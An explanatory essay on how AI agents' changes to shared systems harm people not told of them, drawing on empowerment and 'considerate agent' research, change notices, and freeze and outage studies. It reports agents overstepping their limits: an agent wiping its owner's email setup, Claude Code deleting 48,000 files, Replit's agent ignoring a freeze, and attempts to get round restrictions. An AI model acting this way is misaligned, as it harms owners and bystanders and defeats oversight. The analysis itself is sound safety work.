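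In the best example of an agent treating a shared system as its own, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, and after more pressure it offered to reset its whole email account. It got the researcher's approval and wiped the email setup on its machine, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The reset didn't delete the message, which was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

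The researcher was acting as the user, while the owner was someone else who relied on the system. Ash asked for confirmation, but only from the researcher, who wanted the deletion and had nothing to lose from it. A short message to the owner would probably have saved the email setup. Ash didn't need to search for who would be affected, because it knew who its owner was and could reach him on Discord. The setting was artificial, with a half-finished email tool and a researcher who kept pushing, but asking only the person in the conversation is an easy mistake to make outside a laboratory too.

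### Why these cases can't give a rate

Like the left-pad and Cloudflare outages, most of these incidents drew attention because they went badly. An agent that checks with the right person and then safely deletes an old table doesn't make the news, so we can't use these incidents to estimate how likely an ordinary task is to go wrong.

Companies' own records depend less on what makes news, but they don't supply the missing figure either. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. They include leaks and attempts to get round restrictions as well as damage to other people's work. For its safeguard, Anthropic assembled 52 real examples of overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. That set wouldn't include an action that nobody recognised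 as a problem, and harm to an unseen dependent is especially easy to miss.

This also means the published cases could understate some kinds of harm. If an agent renames a column and an accountant's quarterly figures come out wrong, the accountant may spend a day correcting them without learning that an agent was involved. The agent's user may never hear about the error, and newspapers have no outage to report.

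The size of a deletion also doesn't show how many people it affected. A few weeks before the Swedish case, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files from a developer's personal project, according to TechRadar. That was far more than the one table deleted in the invented shop, but perhaps only the developer needed those files.

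## Why does an agent's change harm people who were not told of it?

A change can harm people even when the user wanted it and the agent made it correctly. People who haven't heard about it keep acting as if the system were the same, and their plans fail. Telling them can prevent that part of the harm without undoing the change. The theory behind this comes mostly from small simulated worlds, where researchers can count exactly what each party gains and loses. The same research helps explain why an agent that serves its user well may ignore everyone else, and how it could consider other people's interests without knowing who they are.

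### Helping one person at another's expense

Developers have built most AI assistants around a single person. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when more people become involved. They note that the standard chat format has one "user" role for human input, and that training favours the response that suits this user. People who never use the assistant can still become involved, for example through a shared system. The review can't show how often this causes harm, because the reviewers left out any study that didn't trace a risk to somebody.

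An assistant can cause this kind of harm without behaving badly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The manager's calendar improves, but everyone else finds it harder to meet. The assistant may not know that these people exist. The paper calls this effect bystander disempowerment, where a bystander is someone who acts in the same place as the user but whom the assistant isn't trying to help.

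To measure the effect, they use empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the state of the world after them:

E(s) = I(next H actions; state after H steps | current state s)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone chooses between left and right with equal probability. If each choice leads to a different square, knowing the choice tells you where the person ends up, so empowerment is one bit. If something blocks both directions, the choice makes no difference and empowerment is zero.

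The accountant in the invented shop loses empowerment in this sense. While the table exists, the accountant gets figures only by running the quarterly job. After the agent deletes the table, there are no figures whether or not the accountant runs the job.

A total for the bystander, J_B, adds up empowerment over a whole run, with later steps counting slightly less. Yang and colleagues then compare the assistant with a reference assistant in the same world:

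D_B = J_B(with the reference assistant) − J_B(with the trained assistant)

If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-offs than the reference does, and ε the most that the bystander gains from everything else. If ηδ is greater than ε, the bystander loses empowerment overall. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It is useful because it locates the cause in the assistant's choices, since a world can offer many trade-offs that an assistant never takes.

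Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, scored a point on reaching it and then received a new goal. Boxes blocked their way, and the assistant could move them. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective rewarded the bystander's welfare. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

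| What the assistant could do | Objective: raise the user's empowerment | Objective: reach the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no statistically significant difference for the two weaker ones, even though the layouts were the same. More ability didn't always mean more harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this made it less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

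The paper's hypothesis about the 96% is that an assistant pursuing the user's goal may treat the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with that goal, and freeze the bystander to remove it. In the runs examined closely, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. The empowerment objective estimated the user's prospects by assuming that the bystander moved at random, so an assistant with that objective had already allowed for the movement and had less reason to stop it.

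Other layouts produced less dramatic harm. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, so moving the box would not have helped the user.

The trapped bystander shows a weakness in the measure. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by luck, so even an assistant that did nothing would have counted as disempowering. The percentages therefore include failures to help as well as harm the assistant caused. The layouts were also unusual by design, since the program that generated them placed boxes around the user to give the assistant something to do. The rates show that an assistant can harm bystanders without intending to, but they don't estimate how often this happens on databases or servers.

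An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, weighting the two people equally. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest. However, the user's empowerment fell significantly.

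A paying user may not want their agent to accept a worse result for a stranger's sake. Yang and colleagues say there is no agreed way to set the weights. Their method also assumes that the assistant knows what actions each bystander can take, but the shop's agent doesn't know that the accountant exists.

### Giving weight to people the agent can't name

An agent can take people it doesn't know about into account by reasoning about what they might need. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reward that teaches an agent to do this by trial and error. In the basic version, the agent acts alone and other people use the same environment afterwards.

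Let s be the state before an action, a the action and s′ the state after it. The agent's ordinary reward for its task is r₁(s, a, s′). At each step before the last, it receives this reward multiplied by a number α₁. At the last step, it receives:

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function, which gives the outcome that someone who acts later can expect from a given starting state. P(V) is the probability the agent assigns to that value function, and Σ adds up the results for all the candidate functions. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, or for the same if it equals 1. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own task and other people's prospects count, respectively, so an agent with α₂ at zero ignores everyone else.

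The formula doesn't specify how many other people there are. Three value functions could represent three people, one person with three possible needs, or three groups. One of the functions can also represent the possibility that nobody will ever use the table.

Suppose the shop's agent doesn't know who else might use the table, but estimates a 5% chance that somebody needs it and would lose 16 hours of work without it. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is 5% of 16 hours, or 48 minutes. If an hour of anyone's time counts the same, the agent should leave the table alone when deleting it would save the owner only ten minutes, but delete it when that would save two hours.

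The probabilities add up to one, however, so the sum is an average. If a thousand people each lose an hour and each has an equally likely value function, the formula gives a loss of one hour, the same as for one person. To make the result reflect how many people are affected, a designer has to put their combined loss into a single value function. Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that gives each person or group a separate coefficient and adds up the results, but it needs a list of those people or groups.

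An average can also be high when the outcome is disastrous for one person. The worst-case version replaces the sum with the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero. This protects people from rare, severe losses, but the size of the probability no longer matters. In the shop, a one-in-a-million chance that somebody needs the table would count as a loss of 16 hours, and the owner might never be able to delete anything.

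The published version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compares these formulas in a small experiment. Six figures, each with its own entrance to a grid, all wanted to play with the same doll, and the first had to decide where to leave it. With no reward for considering others, the first figure took the doll with it when it left. Under the expected-value formula, it left the doll as close as possible to the majority. Under the worst-case formula, it chose the spot that minimised the distance for whoever was furthest away. A third formula penalised making others worse off than at the start but gave no credit for making them better off. Under this formula, the first figure left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have made the sixth worse off.

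The third formula is probably closest to what people expect of someone working on a shared system, since few would want the agent to redesign the accountant's job as a favour. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest a compromise between the average and the worst case, which gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns.

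An agent can spare others a large loss while giving up little itself. In an experiment from the 2021 version, two figures each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key. When α₂, the weight the first figure gave to the second's score, was near zero, the first figure left with the key. It scored −24, while the second scored −123, including a loss of 100 for failing to finish. Returning the key lowered the first figure's score by one point and raised the second's by 90, so it was worth doing once α₂ rose above 1/90, or about 0.011. Once α₂ passed 1, the first figure waited and let the second use the key first, which changed their scores from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25 and left the total unchanged.

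In another of their experiments, a large coefficient made the first figure carry materials for the second, which lowered the first's score by more than it raised the second's, so the average fell. The exact thresholds depend on scores the researchers chose, such as the 100 points for failing. But the pattern seems plausible outside the grid, where a short message often takes its sender very little effort compared with what it can save a reader.

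An agent needs to consider whether other people could cope with a change, not only whether it could. The 2022 experiments included a method, adapted from work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, that made the agent preserve its own ability to do other people's tasks. A tall agent using this method put the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to reach it. Another wiped down a kitchen after using peanuts but didn't disinfect it, so a cook with an allergy couldn't use the kitchen. An AI agent might make the same mistake when it moves a file, because it can find the file by searching the whole disk in seconds, which the accountant's job can't do.

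### When a correct change makes a belief false

The value V(s′) depends only on the state the agent leaves behind. That is reasonable if everyone can see the new state, but the accountant can't see the shop's database from another office. Empowerment also takes little account of what people know. Yang and colleagues estimated it by having the figures move at random, so the estimate was the same whether or not anyone understood what had changed.

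Checking what the user authorised doesn't fill this gap either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a test of 201 tasks in which agents write to shared records. The test checks every change an agent makes along the way and counts any change the user didn't authorise as collateral damage. It would catch an agent that edited the wrong customer's record, but it would miss the deletion of the shop's table because the owner asked for it.

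*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as an unintended change to what others know or believe. Such a change can happen even when a person's beliefs stay the same. The accountant believes that the table exists, which is true on Monday but false on Tuesday, after the deletion. Since nobody can know something false, the accountant has lost knowledge without noticing.

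An agent can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving things to places they don't know about. It can even cause harm by giving someone a true belief. During a pandemic, for example, a virtual assistant might correctly tell Bob that the mall is open, and Bob might go and catch the disease there.

Klassen and colleagues include such effects in the agent's reward by replacing V(s) with V(h, s), where h is the person's history (everything they have observed and done so far) and s is the actual state. The history determines what the person will do, with results that depend on the state. If nothing in the accountant's history shows that the table was deleted, the accountant will run the job as usual, and V(h, s) is low because the job needs that table.

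In a simulated kitchen, a robot cooked a meal and left before a human came in. The human hadn't seen what the robot did and couldn't see inside closed cupboards. Each action carried a one-point penalty. The researchers compared three robots: one that used V(h, s), one that had no reward for considering the human, and one that considered the human but assumed the human could see everything. The table shows the extra penalty for the human.

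| Experiment | What the human didn't know | Robot using V(h, s) | Robot ignoring the human | Robot assuming the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Where the dishes now were | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | Where the utensils now were | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Where the dishes now were, and the human would check only one cupboard | 0 | Human couldn't finish | 0 |
| D | That the floor was wet | 0 | −10 | −10 |
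| E | That the food in a cupboard had expired | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In A, B and C, the utensils started in a corner cupboard and the dishes in one on the right. One robot ignored the human and put everything in the corner cupboard, which was quickest. Another assumed the human could see everything and put all the items in the right-hand cupboard, which was closer for the human. The robot using V(h, s) didn't know which items the human wanted, so it put everything back where it had been and lost four points by doing so.

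Experiment B is most like a well-meant tidy-up. The robot chose an arrangement that would have been better for anyone who could see it, and the human still lost a point by looking in the old place first. That loss was small, but C shows how much the harm depends on what the person does next. In C, the robot that ignored the human made the same rearrangement as in A. The human in A tried the other cupboard and lost seven points, while the human in C gave up and couldn't finish. Most scripts behave like the human in C. The accountant's quarterly job looks for one table by name and won't search the database for a replacement.

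In D, the kitchen had a wet floor and a warning sign. A robot that took the shortest route knocked the sign over, and the human slipped and lost ten points. The robot using V(h, s) took two extra steps to go around the sign.

Experiment E reversed the problem. If the robot left a cupboard open, the human saw food they hadn't known about but couldn't tell that it had expired, so they ate it and got sick. Only the robot using V(h, s) took the extra step of closing the door.

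These results illustrate how the harm arises but don't measure its size in practice. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand. They also set α₂ at 4.01 and α₁ at 1, so the robot counted a point lost by the human as about four of its own. A robot that gave the human's losses less weight might not have walked back to the second cupboard.

### What a notice is worth

The kitchen robot could protect the human's beliefs only by putting things back, leaving the sign alone or closing a door. It couldn't send a message. AI agents often can, and V(h, s) suggests a way to work out what a message is worth, although Klassen and colleagues didn't test this and it is an inference from their formula. Write h + n for the history of someone who has also read a notice n. The worth of the notice to that person is:

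V(h + n, s) − V(h, s)

The notice changes what the person knows, and therefore what they do. It doesn't bring back the table or move the dishes, so the state s is the same in both terms. The notice is worth nothing if the person would have done the same thing without it.

The same reasoning divides the harm of an unannounced change into two parts. Let s₀ be the state the person would have faced without the change and s₁ the state after it. Then:

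V(h, s₀) − V(h, s₁) = [V(h, s₀) − V(h + n, s₁)] + [V(h + n, s₁) − V(h, s₁)]

Some of the harm from an agent's change would affect people even if they knew about it. The rest happens because they weren't told, and the value of a notice is the amount of this additional harm it would have prevented.

Suppose the shop keeps backups for 30 days, and the agent deletes the table two months before the quarterly job runs. If nobody tells the accountant, the job fails after the last backup has expired, and the accountant spends 16 hours rebuilding the figures from invoices. If a notice arrives within the 30 days, the accountant asks for the backup and adapts the job in three hours. The deletion therefore accounts for three of the 16 hours, and the lack of notice accounts for the other 13.

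The timing of a notice determines what its reader can still do. If the notice arrived before the deletion, the accountant could copy the table in 15 minutes, saving 15 hours and 45 minutes. If it arrived after the backups had expired, it would save at most some time working out why the job had failed. The formula also leaves out the chance that the accountant objects and the owner cancels the deletion, which would change the state as well as the accountant's knowledge.

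The wet-floor experiment comes closest to testing this. The sign is a kind of notice and doesn't change how wet the floor is, yet the human lost ten points when the sign was down and none when it was up. The sign isn't a perfect match for a change notice, because it is a physical object in the kitchen and therefore part of the state, but it helps the human only by providing information.

A notice can't always remove the whole penalty. In A, telling the human that the dishes were in the corner cupboard would have prevented the wasted trip to the right-hand cupboard, but the human would still have had to walk further because the corner cupboard was less convenient.

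Comparing outcomes with and without a message is established in research on cooperating machines. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) describes a model in which several agents each see only part of the situation and can send messages at a penalty, and notes that communication can raise the value of their best joint plan. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) applies a similar comparison to two agents trying to meet. They communicate at the earliest time when a message lowers the total penalty they expect to incur in meeting. When the penalty for messages was small, it was best to send them early, almost regardless of how far apart the agents had started.

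Those agents share a goal, so each benefits when the other is better informed. The shop's agent gains nothing for its user by saving the accountant's time, so it has a reason to send the notice only if it gives some weight to other people, as α₂ does. If there is a 5% chance that somebody needs the table, a one-line notice within the 30 days saves an expected 39 minutes (5% of 13 hours) and takes about a minute to write.

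A notice can also let the user keep the benefit of a change. Without one, others could expect to lose 48 minutes to the deletion, more than the ten minutes it saved the owner. With advance notice, their expected loss falls to 5% of 15 minutes, or 45 seconds, and the deletion becomes worthwhile. The joint reward that Yang and colleagues tried also protected the bystander, but it left the user significantly worse off.

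That calculation assumes the accountant reads the message. If only one person in ten reads such notices, 39 minutes becomes about four. Announcing every minor change would probably lower that share further. The agent also needs somewhere to put a notice for a person it can't name, such as a page or channel that users of the database already check.

Some notices do harm. The open cupboard in E gave the human true but incomplete information, and the human would have been better off without it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI system who each have only part of the relevant information. It proves that giving them a richer set of possible messages can't lower their expected payoff if both play optimally, because they can ignore any extra messages that don't help. That result doesn't apply to E, because the human there followed a fixed policy of eating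 food on sight.

People often know only part of what changed. If a notice tells the accountant to use a new table but doesn't mention that the table leaves out refunds, the job will run without errors and produce the wrong accounts. A notice therefore has to include whatever the reader needs to act on it safely.

*Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) describes a planner that can favor plans that leave others with particular beliefs. In one test, four simulated agents could move around and make announcements. The shortest plan the planner found for the goal alone had four steps. With added preferences for the agents to have true beliefs, it found an 11-step plan that satisfied 15 of the 32 preferences, one fewer than the most any plan could satisfy.

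The agents in that test could also make false announcements, and the planner could just as easily favor outcomes in which others are mistaken. The planner also gave every belief the same weight. In the shop, it matters far more whether the accountant knows about the deleted table than about a renamed log file, and V(h + n, s) − V(h, s) would reflect that difference.

### People missing from the probabilities

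All of this research heavily simplifies how people behave. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' grid followed a fixed planning rule and never adapted to the assistant. A real accountant whose job had failed once might start keeping a private copy of the table, which would make the next notice less useful. In the basic version of the considerate reward, everyone else waits until the agent has finished, but people and scripts may be using a database while an agent edits it.

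The considerate reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will still finish under certain conditions, including that every step gives it a negative reward and that future rewards aren't discounted. They also note that different people's gains and losses may be on different scales, which makes the caring coefficients hard to set.

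The most serious gap for an agent on a real system is where to get P(V), the probabilities for what other people might need. The researchers supplied them in the experiments. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn them by watching the environment, running simulations or asking many people, but they didn't try this. Klassen and colleagues suggest inferring what people want from their behaviour. They add that the agent needs only the average value over the possibilities, which is easier to obtain than the full distribution.

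If the probabilities are wrong, the agent can do harm while appearing considerate. Suppose the shop's agent never considers that someone outside the business might read the table, and so gives this zero probability. Deleting the table then has no expected harm, and a notice has no expected benefit. The worst-case version wouldn't protect the accountant either, because it covers only possibilities with a probability above zero.

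## Do maintenance windows and freezes reduce harm when an agent makes the change?

Maintenance windows and freezes can sometimes protect people the agent never thinks of, which a change notice can't do. They move the change away from a bad time, and that protects everyone who relies on the system then. For example, a standing end-of-quarter freeze in the shop would protect that quarter's figures even if nobody remembered the accountant's job.

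It is less clear how much harm the two practices prevent. The evidence comes from human teams, mostly at very large companies studying themselves. There is fairly good evidence that freezes move faults away from bad moments, but only weak evidence that they prevent faults. Moving faults is probably the more important effect for agents, since an agent can work at any hour but the people who repair the damage can't.

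### Facebook's quiet weeks

Maurer reports in *Fail at Scale* (2015) that Facebook had far fewer incidents on weekends, although traffic was steady all week. An incident was any event in which the service missed internal reliability targets and set off an alert. The only two weeks without incidents in one six-month period were Christmas week and the week when employees were expected to write reviews of each other's work. Maurer thinks the site ran better at these times because engineers were too busy with other things to change it.

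The review week seems more informative than Christmas. Christmas and weekends differ from ordinary days in other ways, such as what people do on the site, but Facebook's users had no reason to behave differently during the review week, and the engineers were presumably at work. Still, it is a single week, and Maurer doesn't give the number of changes in each week, so the link between fewer changes and fewer incidents is an inference. Most of the incidents were also too minor for users to notice.

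Engineers stopped making changes because they were away or busy, not because of a freeze. The figures also don't show whether the postponed changes caused incidents later.

Changes also cause many problems at other companies. Google's *Introduction* to its book on running large services attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. *Incidents*, a blogger's analysis of a sample of incidents, found that changes triggered about a third of the harm to customers. The two figures needn't conflict, because the first is a share of outages and the second is a share of harm. If Google's estimate is right, even a total freeze would leave about three in ten outages, and the estimate doesn't cover what happens when the freeze ends.

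### A freeze that lets most changes through

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since produced the most detailed study of freezes, *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025). Meta used to block all changes during its most sensitive periods. Engineers objected because many of their changes, such as those to internal tools, couldn't have caused an outage for users. Meta then tried blocking only the risky changes, so it needed a way to identify them.

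The researchers compared three ways of choosing which changes to hold, testing each on past changes when they already knew which had caused outages. The first used a list of the folders that experts considered most dangerous. The other two used statistical models, one scoring each file and the other scoring each change as a whole. The table shows the results if each had held 27.3% of all changes.

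| How Meta chose which changes to hold | Outage-causing changes held | Outage-causing changes let through |
|---|---|---|
| Folders listed by experts | 38% | 62% |
| Risk score for each file | 56% | 44% |
| Risk score for each change | 61% | 39% |

Holding 27.3% of changes at random would have held about 27.3% of the outage-causing ones, so the experts did only somewhat better than chance. The best model still let through about two in five outage-causing changes. In both models, one of the strongest warning signs was that an earlier change to the same file had caused an outage.

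Meta then used the models in real freezes. Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, the file model flagged 26% of changes. Engineers got some of these through by giving a reason, and about 17% of all changes had to wait until the three days ended. Meta had no outages in that time.

The bigger test was the following winter, from mid-November to January, when Meta used the model that scores whole changes. The model flagged only 16% of them. Compared with the previous winter, engineers released 42% more changes and Meta had 52% fewer outages, or about two-thirds fewer outages per change.

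That is a large improvement, but it's hard to know how much of it to credit to the model. Mockus and colleagues had no control group, so other improvements Meta made during the year could have contributed. They also don't give the number of outages, and a fall from four to two would be much weaker evidence than a fall from 400 to 200. Most importantly, Meta had a freeze in both winters, so the study compares a selective freeze with an earlier kind and doesn't show what would have happened without one.

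Mockus and colleagues say the main purpose of a weekend freeze at Meta is to delay an outage until a weekday, when engineers are at work. The longer freezes at the end of the year may also make a change safer, because engineers find out why the model flagged it and can fix the problem while they wait.

Meta (2025) later wrote that risk scoring had helped it eliminate major freezes. During one sensitive event in 2024, its engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". Meta was promoting its own technology and gave no incident figures, but the result is still good evidence that a blanket freeze mostly blocks harmless changes.

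### What happens to the changes that wait

A freeze delays changes but doesn't remove them. Charity Majors co-founded Honeycomb, which sells tools for finding faults in live systems. Her central argument in *Friday Deploy Freezes Are Exactly Like Murdering Puppies* (2019), a well-known attack on freezes, is that engineers who can't release their work pile it up and later release it all together. By then they have forgotten half of what they did, and a fault could be anywhere in the batch. Majors adds that the worst outages of her life all came after holiday freezes.

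Her memory of bad outages isn't a measurement, and her company sells an alternative to freezing. But we can check the argument with some invented numbers. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. Over 14 days the team makes 280 changes, with an expected 280 × 0.005 = 1.4 faults. A freeze doesn't alter that number. It only determines when the faults arrive:

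| | One day's 20 changes | All 280 changes together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one fault | 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5% | 1 − 0.995²⁸⁰ ≈ 75% |
| Chance of two or more faults at once | about 0.4% | about 41% |
| Changes to search for the culprit | 20 | 280 |

A team that released its changes daily would have the same 75% chance of at least one fault at some point in the fortnight, so the disadvantages of the big release are in the other two rows. Searching 280 changes needn't take 14 times as long as searching 20. If the team can test half of the remaining changes at a time, it can find a single fault among 280 changes in at most nine tests, compared with five for 20 changes. Two faults at once are more troublesome, because the service may stay broken after the team removes one of them.

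Whether the freeze is worthwhile then depends on how much damage a fault would do during the freeze period. Say a fault does ten times as much damage in the two weeks before Christmas as in January, and releasing everything together makes each fault three times as damaging as in a normal January release. The expected damage is 14 units without the freeze (1.4 × 10) and 4.2 with it (1.4 × 3). In an ordinary fortnight, it would be 1.4 without the freeze and 4.2 with it. On these numbers, Majors is right to oppose routine Friday freezes but wrong to oppose a Christmas freeze at an online shop.

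The calculation leaves out the harm that releasing many changes at once can do even when none of them is faulty. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes such a case on 30 September 2026. A temporary restriction had paused software updates for a group of network gateways. When it expired, a large number of updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways all requested their settings from the same service. An earlier, unrelated change had slowed that service, and the requests overwhelmed it. For nearly six hours, customers in more than 30 regions had trouble managing their networks, and some temporarily lost their connections. Microsoft now plans to resume paused updates in stages. Orosz gives companies similar advice about January, and lists the rush to finish work before a freeze as another downside of freezes.

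A delay in one part of a system can also make a sensible change elsewhere dangerous. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a payments outage at Google in March 2022. Engineers had removed every use of a database field from the code, then deleted the field. But one part of the system was slow to receive new releases, so its live version still used the field, and customers couldn't complete their payments. An agent could easily make this mistake during a freeze, because the code it reads may be weeks ahead of the code that is running.

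Majors has since softened her position, or at least stated it more carefully. In *On Friday Deploys*, posted on charity.wtf in December 2025, she accepts that freezes before holidays and big events are probably sensible for teams that can't find faults before their customers do, which she thinks is most teams. She still calls a freeze "a hack, not a virtue", and advises teams that want one to freeze merges, not deploys. Merging adds a finished change to the shared copy of the code, ready for the next deployment. A team that stops merging can do other work during the freeze and won't have a backlog of changes to deploy in January. She also warns that systems used to daily releases tend to break when nobody releases anything for two weeks, for example because a program slowly runs out of memory without its usual restart. She suggests running the release process every day or two with no new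 code.

### Who is awake when the agent isn't tired

Part of the case for maintenance windows and freezes seems to disappear when an agent makes the change, because an agent doesn't get tired at night or rush to finish before leaving work. Google cites avoiding fatigue and inattention as a reason to automate releases.

But Meta freezes changes on weekends because someone has to deal with any outage, not to make engineers more careful. A person usually has to do that even when an agent caused the outage. The problem is worse for a lone user. Suppose the shop owner goes away for two weeks and leaves an agent making 20 changes a day, with the same 0.5% chance of a fault in each. She can expect 1.4 faults. If nobody else would notice them, each will last an average of about seven days before she gets back, for a total of roughly ten days of faults. If the agent holds its changes until she returns,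 and each fault then takes two days to find and fix because there are so many changes to search, the total is under three days.

The comparison depends heavily on whether the agent can notice its own faults. If it catches nine in ten within minutes, the ten days shrink to one, and the freeze can prevent little further harm. The agent can catch a checkout page that stops loading by loading the page itself, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong figure in the accountant's report.

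Agents also make more changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with agents accounting for more than 80% of the increase. The average change roughly doubled in size, and the share that a colleague reviewed within 24 hours fell. If the team in the earlier example made 51% more changes, it would have about 423 waiting after two weeks, with an 88% chance of at least one fault among them. An agent that wrote 200 changes a day through the freeze would leave 2,800 waiting, with 14 expected faults. Majors's advice about merges is therefore more important for agents than for people. An agent told not to release anything should usually also stop preparing changes for that system and work on something else.

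Meta has responded by slowing its agents' changes to the shared code. Each type of automated task has a daily limit, ranging from 10 changes to 2,000 for types with a good record. Meta also restricts when changes can go in automatically, and an approved change waits for a set time during which a person can still reject it. This wait is close to a very short freeze on every change, and it also serves as notice.

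Changes that went through Meta's automated review caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. The lower rate isn't strong evidence for the limits, because Meta admitted only changes it had already judged to be low-risk, and those should have caused fewer incidents anyway. Adams and colleagues also didn't test the limits or the delay separately. Still, a company with very capable agents and good reason to use them quickly found it necessary to control the timing of their work.

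All of this assumes that the agent obeys the freeze, which Replit's agent did not.

### Choosing the hour

To settle the conflict between a quiet hour and an hour when someone can make repairs, the agent or its user can estimate the expected harm from a fault:

expected harm = chance of a fault × people affected per hour × (hours to notice it + hours to repair it)

Moving the work to the middle of the night reduces the second term but may greatly increase the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty change stops the shop's customers from placing orders, and the owner needs half an hour to repair it once she knows. During the day she notices within 15 minutes, but at night she doesn't find out until she gets up at eight.

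| When the change happens | Average orders per hour while the shop is down | Time until repair | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40 | 45 minutes | 30 |
| 3 a.m., with the owner asleep | 4 | 5 hours 30 minutes | 22 |
| 8 a.m., with the owner awake | 12 | 45 minutes | 9 |
| 3 a.m., if the agent notices and undoes the change | 2 | 15 minutes | Fewer than 1 |

Making a change at three in the morning is barely better than making it at noon if everyone who could fix a fault is asleep. The best time for a person to make a change is a fairly quiet hour at the start of the day. Night becomes a good option again if an agent can detect the fault and reverse the change, which is an advantage agents have over a person working alone.

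Deleting the accountant's table would not lose any orders, whatever the hour, and only the accountant, who works office hours, could notice a problem. The agent should choose the hour based on who would notice this particular fault, which may have nothing to do with website traffic.

The amount of traffic at the time of a change sometimes matters a great deal. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft began a planned update to an internal service in Sweden at 9:38 UTC, late morning there and a peak time for the region. The update emptied the service's cache, which stores recent answers so that other systems don't have to look them up again. Heavy customer use and two other defects drove traffic to the system behind the cache to about 20 times its normal level. Customers had trouble using AI models hosted there for almost six hours. At a quieter hour, the same update would have sent fewer requests to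 that system. Microsoft's engineers were investigating within half an hour of the first failures, but the repair was slow because they took most of the day to work out what was happening.

Changes made at a quiet hour can also disrupt users. AWS Community, a site for users of Amazon's cloud, describes a startup whose staff stayed late to release new versions because they thought most customers would have gone home. They eventually learned that some customers, who hadn't stood out in the average traffic, depended on the product outside business hours, and they had to move the window. AWS's *Ensure on-demand deployment capabilities* recommends building systems so that a team can release during normal working hours without significant disruption. Changes that can be made this way don't need a quiet hour, but the recommendation isn't much help to an agent that has to restart someone's only database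 tonight.

### When the work outgrows the plan

A well-timed maintenance window protects people only if the change stays roughly the size its planners expected. On 23 July 2026, between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Pacific time, some people got errors from ChatGPT, from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from the service other companies use to run OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure supplier was doing routine network maintenance when the supplier's own system extended the work to devices nobody had meant to include. This cut off traffic into and out of a region. After service began to recover, the supplier's automatic protection against attacks started dropping legitimate traffic, which caused a second wave of failures.

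OpenAI doesn't name the supplier, but the start time and description match an outage in Microsoft's West US region. MongoDB warned its customers about the same network failure in *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026), so the outage also affected users of businesses that had no direct dealings with Microsoft. Petri's *Microsoft: West US Azure Outage Was Caused By Network Maintenance Error* describes the work that caused the outage as scheduled maintenance that should have isolated specific devices without interrupting service.

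Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's later review, which describes the change as a repair to a single optical device. A tool for working out what the repair would affect wrongly added every such device carrying traffic out of a data centre. A safety check then approved the plan because it examined the devices one at a time, and each was safe to switch off alone. Together, they were the data centre's connection to the outside world.

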